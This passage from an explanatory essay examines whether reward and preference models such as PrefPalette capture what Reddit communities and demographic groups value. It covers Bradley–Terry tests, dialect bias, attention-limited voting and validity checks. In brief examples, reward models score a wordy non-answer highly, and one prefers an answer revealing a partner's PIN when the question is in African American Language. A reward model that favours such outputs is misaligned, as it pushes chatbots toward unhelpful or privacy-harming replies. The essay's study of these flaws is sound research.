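| Finance | 56.7% | 52.2% | 33% |
| Science | 55.6% | 55.8% | About 100% |
| History | 62.3% | 56.2% | 50% |
| Politics | 59.7% | 58.8% | 91% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0% | 54.0% | 79% |

The last column is calculated from the other two by converting each win rate into a difference in Bradley–Terry scores. In finance, for example, the right name has an advantage of 0.27 over no name and 0.09 over a random name, so by this measure a random name provides two thirds of the benefit of the right one.

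In science and politics, nearly all of the benefit depended on having the right subreddit name, which is good evidence that the model had learned something about particular communities. In history, about half of the benefit remained with a random name, possibly because there were only five history subreddits. Kumar and colleagues don't mention excluding the right name from the random draw, and if they didn't exclude it, a fifth of the "random" names in history would have been correct.

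The results also depend on GPT-4's judgments of what each subreddit's members like. An answer that fits a stereotype of r/Conservative could win whether or not the forum's members would upvote it. Kumar and colleagues had people compare the versions with and without names in eight subreddits, but these people didn't judge the placebo. More than half of them used the relevant subreddit at least occasionally. Overall, the annotators preferred the version with names in 46.5% of comparisons and the version without names in 37.1%, with ties in the rest, though the results for history were mixed.

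Subreddit names helped much less in predicting real votes. Adding the name to a reward model raised its accuracy from 64.1% to 65.2% in history, and by only 0.1 points in science. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the name is redundant when the question already identifies the community. In support, they found that names helped less when a classifier could confidently guess the subreddit from the question.

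Researchers could apply the same test to attribute weights. They would fit signed weights to votes in r/AskHistorians, then predict the winners in new pairs from the forum using three sets of weights: the forum's own, the average across all other forums, and those of a similar forum such as r/History. Suppose the forum's own weights picked the winner 60% of the time and the average weights 59%. Of the ten percentage points above chance, nine would come from preferences that Reddit users share and one from something particular to this forum.

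PrefPalette's attention shares need a slightly different test, because the model calculates new shares for every comment. Researchers could fix the shares at the forum's own averages, measure the accuracy, then substitute the averages from r/RoastMe and measure it again. Both measurements use fixed shares because fixing them at any values could reduce accuracy by itself. Even if the shares are specific to each community, a drop from the substitution might be hard to detect, since all 19 attributes together add only 1.2 points to PrefPalette's accuracy.

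### How much demographics explain

Some research suggests group differences are very small. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a 2026 report on 50,769 decisive votes between chatbots by people in the United Kingdom and the United States, states that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge. Prolific sells access to raters, so it has a commercial interest in what its customers think they need to know about raters.

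The 1% figure comes from predicting how much participants wrote in their optional comments, and doesn't measure which answers they prefer. Each participant talked to two anonymous chatbots, rated them on four qualities, such as communication style and trust, and picked an overall winner. Prolific then sorted the votes by how closely the ratings matched the overall choice. In about 42% of votes, nearly all the ratings favoured the same chatbot. In 41%, the decision depended on some of the qualities while the others tied. In 17%, at least one quality favoured the loser. Age, country, education and ethnicity were almost unrelated to these patterns, with a Cramér's V of about 0.05 (a measure of association between categories that runs from 0 to 1).

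Prolific's evidence about the choices themselves is less direct. Its best models predicted the winner from the conversation about 66% of the time, and adding information about the rater's past reasoning changed this by only about one percentage point. Prolific concludes that people mostly agree about which answer is better. However, participants held their own conversations on subjects they chose, so the data can't directly measure whether they would agree about the same answers. Prolific also hasn't yet had people repeat the same comparisons, so it can't tell how much of the remaining 34% is inconsistency and how much is stable taste.

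Small differences between individuals can add up to a noticeable difference between groups. Prolific reports that some chatbots' rankings differ by three or four places between the US and the UK. Americans tend to favour chatbots known for substance, and Britons those known for style. Suppose 52% of Americans and 48% of Britons prefer chatbot A to chatbot B. With equal numbers from each country, nationality accounts for only 0.16% of the variance in choices, so it is almost useless for predicting what one person will pick. Yet A wins in the US and B wins in the UK, and with 10,000 votes from each country, chance could not plausibly explain the gap.

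Prolific's 1% figure doesn't refute a claim about what r/AskHistorians values, because that claim is about a group. People also join r/AskHistorians because they like what it offers, which probably makes their tastes more alike than those of people in the same demographic category, such as an age group or a country.

After allowing for the overall strength of each chatbot in HUMAINE, Prolific found that an extra standard deviation of length multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 0.96, a slight disadvantage. PRISM's participants, who also came from Prolific, gave longer answers higher ratings. The two samples come from different years and countries, so the participants' tastes may have differed. But PRISM's answers were very short, and people probably welcome an extra sentence more after a short answer than after a long one. This alone could produce length weights of opposite sign for two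 groups with the same taste.

### Reward models and group opinions

Reward models can also match some groups better than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested this on seven open reward models, using questions from American opinion surveys and from PRISM. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle used the softmax function to convert the scores into shares like those in a survey result, for example 55% for "agree" and 45% for "disagree". Elle then compared these shares with the actual responses of each demographic group, using a measure of alignment where 1 is a perfect match.

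Alignment with PRISM's respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models, and alignment depended more on the model than on the group. But the order of the groups by alignment tended to be similar across models. In the American surveys, the average rank correlation between two models was 0.67. The models matched people from the South and people with less formal education best, and matched some religious minorities and people with strong political views worst. Agreement between models on the order was very high for income groups, at 0.91, and almost absent for citizens and non-citizens, at 0.05.

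A model can match a group closely in these rankings without sharing its opinions. If a model gives two answers scores of 0.2 and 0, the softmax turns them into shares of 55% and 45%. These shares are close to those of an evenly divided group and far from those of a group that is 90% in favour, even if the model has learned nothing about the subject. Groups with strong political views probably give more lopsided answers, so models whose scores differ little would match them badly. This could explain part of the agreement between models.

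Elle also added descriptions of a group to the question, for example by telling the model to answer as a woman would. The descriptions had very small effects, and most models matched the groups better without them. Kumar and colleagues had more success with community names, but their model had seen those names throughout training. If a reward model never learned how groups differ, naming a group in the question probably won't make it distinguish between them. Most of Elle's data date from the third quarter of 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

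### Reward models and African American Language

*Rejected Dialects* (2025) examines how 17 reward models handle African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers took questions and pairs of answers from RewardBench and used rules to translate them from mainstream American English into African American Language. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Linguistics students and other speakers of African American Language had checked the rules in earlier work.

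The models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often after translation. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models, and the largest was 7 points. In the PIN example, one model preferred a refusal in the mainstream version but an answer that gave away the PIN in the translated version.

All 17 models also gave higher scores to the mainstream English version of the same text, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They did so even when the question was in African American Language, so training a chatbot on these scores would encourage it to reply in mainstream English.

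The results were different for pairs written by people, mostly social media posts and transcribed speech with mainstream equivalents. Six models significantly preferred the mainstream version, nine preferred the African American Language version, and two had no clear preference. The results may differ because the models were partly reacting to unnatural wording in the rule-based translations, or because the human-written texts had no question attached and didn't resemble the answers that reward models normally score. The finding that reward models penalise the dialect is therefore much less certain than the first set of results suggests.

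The right weight is also unclear. *Rejected Dialects* cites a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Some speakers may want a chatbot to understand the dialect without imitating it. The RewardBench labels can't settle this, because the researchers assumed that the better answer in mainstream English would still be better after translation into the dialect, and didn't ask speakers of the dialect to choose again.

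The loss of accuracy also makes communities harder to compare. If a model is less accurate on one community's language, its measurements of attributes such as formality or directness may be noisier there, which would weaken their correlations with votes. Members of a forum where many people write in African American Language could then seem to care less about these attributes than members of other forums, even if they care just as much. Before comparing weights, researchers would need to check the attribute measurements against the judgements of people from each community.

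## What a match between model and community shows

Suppose researchers made all these checks and found that PrefPalette's heaviest weights in every community belonged to the attributes most closely correlated with its votes. It would be tempting to conclude that the model had learned what each community values. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The weight measures how much the model relies on the attribute.
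2. The correlation measures how much the community values the attribute.
3. The weights and correlations would be unlikely to match unless the model had learned what the community values.

### Does the weight measure reliance?

An attention share can be high even when the attribute barely affects the score. A defender of PrefPalette could answer that meaningless shares would be unlikely to match the votes. If hundreds of shares across 45 communities matched hundreds of correlations, chance would be a poor explanation.

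But the shares could be informative without measuring how much the model relies on each attribute. If PrefPalette's "verbosity" representation also carries information about sources, its high share in r/AskHistorians could fit the votes even if padding an answer didn't change the score PrefPalette gives it. Researchers could test this by padding comments and recording how much PrefPalette's scores change in each community. This test, which needs no voters or annotators, would support the first premise if the scores changed most in the communities where verbosity has the highest share.

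### Does the correlation measure what readers value?

Confounds such as detail are one reason to doubt the second premise. Another is that readers can only reward what they notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, represents this with a small change to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

The sigmoid turns the log-odds into a probability. "Value" means what the reader would think of an answer after taking in everything relevant. The default covers habits, such as picking the answer with a familiar format. Attention is zero if the reader notices nothing that makes the answers differ in value.

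Suppose 60% of readers choose the long answer about town walls, which is a log-odds of 0.4. Very different combinations give this result:

| Default | Attention | Difference in value | Interpretation | Share choosing the long answer if attention doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | The long answer is slightly better | 69% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 4 | The long answer is much better, but few readers notice why | 69% |
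| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | The answers are equally good, and readers pick long ones by habit | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −1 | Readers would prefer the short answer if they read both carefully | 48% |

Xing proves that, with suitable defaults, any set of values can fit the observed choices exactly, so more votes of the same kind can't show which set is right.

Uneven attention can also make a preference model rank answers wrongly when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose answers A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0, but A's advantages are hard to notice. A gets only 52.5% of the votes against B and 52.5% against C, while B gets 62% against C. If each pair is equally common, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes scores A at 0.27, B at 0.33 and C at 0, so it ranks B first.

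Xing also finds that votes in Chatbot Arena contain cycles too large to be sampling noise, as this theory predicts. The cycles are only weak evidence for the theory, because a crowd with mixed tastes can produce them too.

Comparing communities removes some of these problems. A habit of upvoting long posts everywhere on Reddit can't explain why length correlates positively with votes in r/AskHistorians and negatively in r/HighQualityGifs. But readers of r/AskHistorians might have their own habit, such as upvoting essays they haven't finished. Researchers could pay some readers to study both answers closely and see whether their choices change. As the last column of the table shows, this could separate a habit from a real preference, provided closer reading didn't also change the habit.

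### The same votes on both sides

PrefPalette learned from Reddit votes, and Li and colleagues checked its weights against Reddit votes. Anything that distorts the votes therefore affects both sides of the comparison.

For example, suppose readers of r/AskHistorians don't care about length. Suppose also that regular contributors write long answers and upvote each other's work early, and that other readers follow the early votes. Length could then have a correlation of 0.12 with votes. A model that predicted the votes perfectly would favour long answers, and its weight on length would match the correlation even though readers don't value length. Improving a model's vote predictions would make it match the distorted votes more closely.

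Testing on new comments can show that the model didn't just memorise chance patterns in its training data, but the new votes have the same distortion. Agreement between several models has a similar weakness. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) combined the scores of several reward models trained on the same preferences, which reduced errors but didn't remove the ones the models shared. In one example, all the models gave a high score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question.

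A match is strong evidence for one explanation only if it would be unlikely under the rival explanations. Suppose a researcher initially thinks it equally likely that the model learned what readers value, learned a distortion in the votes, or learned nothing relevant. The chance of a match is 80% under each of the first two explanations and 10% under the third. After a match, the probability that the model learned nothing relevant falls from 33% to 6%. The other two probabilities each rise to 47%, so the match doesn't help the researcher decide between them.

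The best defence is a narrower claim. If the claim is only that r/AskHistorians rewards long answers with votes, votes are the right evidence, and the researcher mainly has to rule out memorisation and chance. But Li and colleagues prefer votes to annotators' ratings because they think ratings miss people's "actual preferences". To support a claim about those preferences, they would need evidence that doesn't share the votes' distortions.

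### Evidence that doesn't come from votes

The most direct alternative is to have people choose between answers under controlled conditions. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, these choices contradicted the correlation for jargon but confirmed the one for lists. When only one of two answers in the reward models' training data contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and people also preferred lists in the controlled pairs.

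Researchers could also ask members what they value. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what drives most of their choices and mostly infer their explanations afterwards. If this is right, members' stated criteria may be little better than an outsider's guess.

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found that people can report their own attribute weights much more accurately. Participants made 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much weight they gave each attribute. The average correlation between their reports and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

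People might have inferred their weights from remembered choices, as an outsider could. To test this, the researchers showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer to guess the weights accurately. On average, the observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This suggests that people know something about their own choices that an observer can't see.

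However, accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and the task made introspection unusually easy. About half the participants in the studies of homes used only one attribute, although the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 excluding those participants. Participants also saw the attributes in a list and received instructions to notice how they chose, whereas a Reddit reader who upvotes an essay has no such list. In PRISM, where participants rated ordinary chatbot answers, their survey answers correlated only weakly with what they later said had mattered. Members' reports are therefore useful as a second source, but too unreliable to override all other evidence.

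A community can also state its criteria collectively. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), each community had a designated lead who built consensus about how images should represent its members, then rated AI-generated images on its behalf. These ratings aren't affected by herding or page position, but they depend on one person's judgement. The leads also couldn't consistently separate good representation from image quality. The closest equivalent on r/AskHistorians is the written rules, although they come from moderators rather than voters.

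Combining data sources helps even when each is imperfect. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that two sources together leave fewer possible reward functions than either alone if each can rule out some that the other can't. The proof assumes that the learner correctly models how people produce the data, which is hard to guarantee for votes or self-reports.

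### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Even perfect votes might not show which attributes a model should use. Skalse and colleagues show that different reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even with infinite data. So if length and sources always occur together, no number of votes can separate their effects.

In practice, models can differ even without such a perfect overlap. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for the extent to which models with nearly equal performance rely on different inputs. For each model size, Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the initial training of a language model five times and trained five reward models from each version, changing only the random seeds. The standard deviation of the 25 models' accuracy was less than one percentage point on tests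 of summaries and of helpful dialogue. Yet two models from different initial runs chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. This doesn't prove that the models relied on different attributes, because some of the 16 answers were probably almost equally good.

The language model from which a reward model is trained can also influence which values the reward model favours. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical preferences, then repeated their earlier test of one-word answers. The Llama version favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", more than the Gemma version did, while the Gemma version more strongly favoured words about relationships, such as "friends".

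Training on about 77,000 preferences narrowed the gap early but never closed it. Training on about 100,000 preferences from a different collection largely removed it, though a model based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two. PrefPalette uses only Llama models, and its attributes include achievement and benevolence, so its weights on those two could partly reflect Llama rather than Reddit. Li and colleagues could check this by retraining PrefPalette from another language model and seeing whether the community profiles stay the same.

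This weakens the third premise in a different way than shared data does. If several equally accurate models have different weights, some of them may match the correlations by chance, so a researcher who checks only one model learns little about whether the training method reliably finds what a community values.

### Putting the weights into words

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) try to reduce this ambiguity by limiting the attributes a model can use. They give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People would guess that the student wanted small classes and wouldn't consider alphabetical order, but nothing in a standard preference model favours one explanation over the other.

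Their method has a language model write reasons for choosing each of two options, then condenses the reasons into a short list of named dimensions. Examples are privacy and tradition for moral dilemmas, and humour and suspense for films. The language model judges which options have more of each dimension, and the researchers use these judgements to find a direction in the embedding for each one. The preference model then uses only those directions.

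The researchers tested ten named dimensions for moral dilemmas and ten for films. Each person made 20 choices, with 450 people judging dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Among participants who gave no other feedback, the named dimensions predicted choices not used in the fitting better than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

This is good evidence that the dimensions are relevant. But ten unnamed directions from principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which the options vary most, did equally well for films. So accuracy alone can't show that people chose films for their humour or suspense.

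After each choice, other participants saw three statements about themselves, such as "You prioritize moral integrity", and could confirm or remove them. This feedback raised accuracy by 4.5 points for dilemmas. For films, accuracy changed by −0.7 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. People still preferred the summary of their film tastes that used their feedback, by an average of 1.07 points on a six-point scale. The preference was weaker for dilemmas, at 0.47 points, although the feedback had improved the predictions there.

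People evidently liked a description of their taste even though it predicted their choices no better, perhaps because they recognised statements they had just approved. The comparison is slightly rough because participants judged summaries made with the model's original settings, which the researchers later tuned to measure accuracy. In a different version, participants could adjust how strongly each statement applied, and this improved accuracy for films by 2.6 points.

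In a similar test on r/AskHistorians, researchers would show members a profile with "verbosity" and "stimulation" at the top and ask whether it sounded right. The members' agreement would make the profile more plausible, but researchers would still have to test whether it predicted what members choose.

### Interpreting matches and mismatches

Psychologists have long had similar problems with tests of personality and ability. Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed two requirements in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and measurements of different traits should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations, partly because results from the same method can agree for reasons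 unrelated to the trait.

To apply this to PrefPalette, researchers could measure how much length and stimulation each affect its scores in all 45 communities, then have readers in each community choose between controlled pairs of comments with the votes hidden. If length raises the scores most in the communities whose readers choose longer comments, that is convergent evidence. If the effect of length on the scores predicts readers' taste for stimulation as well as it predicts their taste for length, the model has probably learned something more general, such as which communities like effortful comments.

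Li and colleagues' check has elements of both requirements, since it includes heavily and lightly weighted attributes. But its two sides share the votes as a method, and every possible result has more than one explanation:

| Weight | Correlation with votes | Simplest interpretation | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Present | Readers value the attribute and the model learned this | A distortion in the votes affects both; the attribute accompanies something else readers value |
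| High | Absent | The model gives weight to something readers don't value | There are too few pairs; the attribute hardly varies; readers with opposite tastes cancel out |
| Low | Present | The model missed something readers value | The model detects it through another attribute or the main text; the correlation is confounded and the model correctly ignores it |
| Low | Absent | The attribute doesn't matter to readers or the model | Moderators removed the examples that would show a preference; the measurements are too noisy |

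A mismatch doesn't prove the model wrong. Suppose readers of r/AskHistorians care only about sources, and two models learn from their votes. One rewards length because sourced answers are long, and the other rewards sources directly. Length correlates with votes, so a check of the weight each model gives to length would pass the first model and fail the second, even though the second is better. Testing both models on answers padded with extra text but no new sources would reverse the results.

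It can also be hard to decide what counts as a distortion. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, which updates Campbell and Fiske's framework, lists ambiguous distinctions between traits and methods among the problems with later statistical versions of it. If readers upvote long answers to encourage experts to keep writing, this could be a quirk of voting or something the community values. Researchers have to decide which they want to measure before they can interpret the result.

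### A month later

Even a correct match describes a community only at a particular time. Li and colleagues trained PrefPalette on votes from 2022. Its average accuracy was 84.9% on other posts from that year but 69.3% on posts from January 2023, so it lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing.

Li and colleagues describe PrefPalette's 15.6-point drop as strong temporal robustness because the alternatives did worse. The text-only model dropped by 24.7 points. But the version with posting times and no attributes dropped by 15.7, so the attributes hardly affected the size of the drop. PrefPalette led that version by 1.2 points in 2022 and 1.3 in January, which suggests that whatever the attributes contributed was fairly stable.

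It seems unlikely that so many communities changed their tastes in a month. The model may have learned what people liked to read about in 2022, such as particular news stories or games. This would help with other posts from 2022 but less with new subjects. Differences in how the votes accumulated could also contribute.

The fall in overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that r/AskHistorians stopped valuing verbosity, if it ever did. A model can keep the same correct weight on length while its predictions about subjects get worse. To find out whether the community's preference changed, researchers could measure how length affects both the votes and the model's scores in January and compare the results with 2022.

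Theory also gives reasons for caution about new settings. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for systems that take a series of actions, a reward function can fit the training data perfectly and still give essentially arbitrary values where a new environment works differently. This result depends on rewards that vary with an action's outcome, so it doesn't apply directly to scoring comments. But if moderators at r/AskHistorians started allowing short, sourced answers, the scores from a model that had treated length and sources as interchangeable would depend on which it weighted more, and its old accuracy wouldn't predict how well it would do.

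### Describing a taste and endorsing it

If every premise held, researchers would know what a community values, but they would still have to decide whether an AI system should act on those values.

One reason to follow votes is that readers of r/RoastMe know better than a developer what makes a good insult, and votes let many of them influence the result. Ignoring the votes wouldn't make a system neutral, because a reward model can keep some of the values of the language model it started from, as Christian and colleagues found. The developer's choice of that model would then have more influence.

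The argument against matching a community's preferences is that people can reward things that harm them or others. For example, Chatbot Arena users often vote against responses that refuse toxic requests. Li and colleagues warn that better models of a community's preferences could reinforce echo chambers, amplify misinformation and help people manipulate users through political messages or advertising. A model that serves the majority can also neglect community members who disagree with the majority.

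High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model represents the group fairly. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) tested models that predict people's opinions. Accuracy explained only 5–14% of the variation in three measures of how faithfully the models preserved the group's preferences, and no model produced statistically plausible approval rates. A developer who used such a model in place of a vote could misrepresent the group even if the model predicted most individual opinions correctly.

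Votes seem a reasonable guide when the stakes are low and members have chosen to take part, as with the style of jokes on a humour forum, but they are a poor guide to whether a historical claim is true or a request is safe. On r/AskHistorians, readers vote only on answers that pass moderation. A developer could likewise check answers for accuracy and sources first, then use the community's preferences to choose among the ones that pass.
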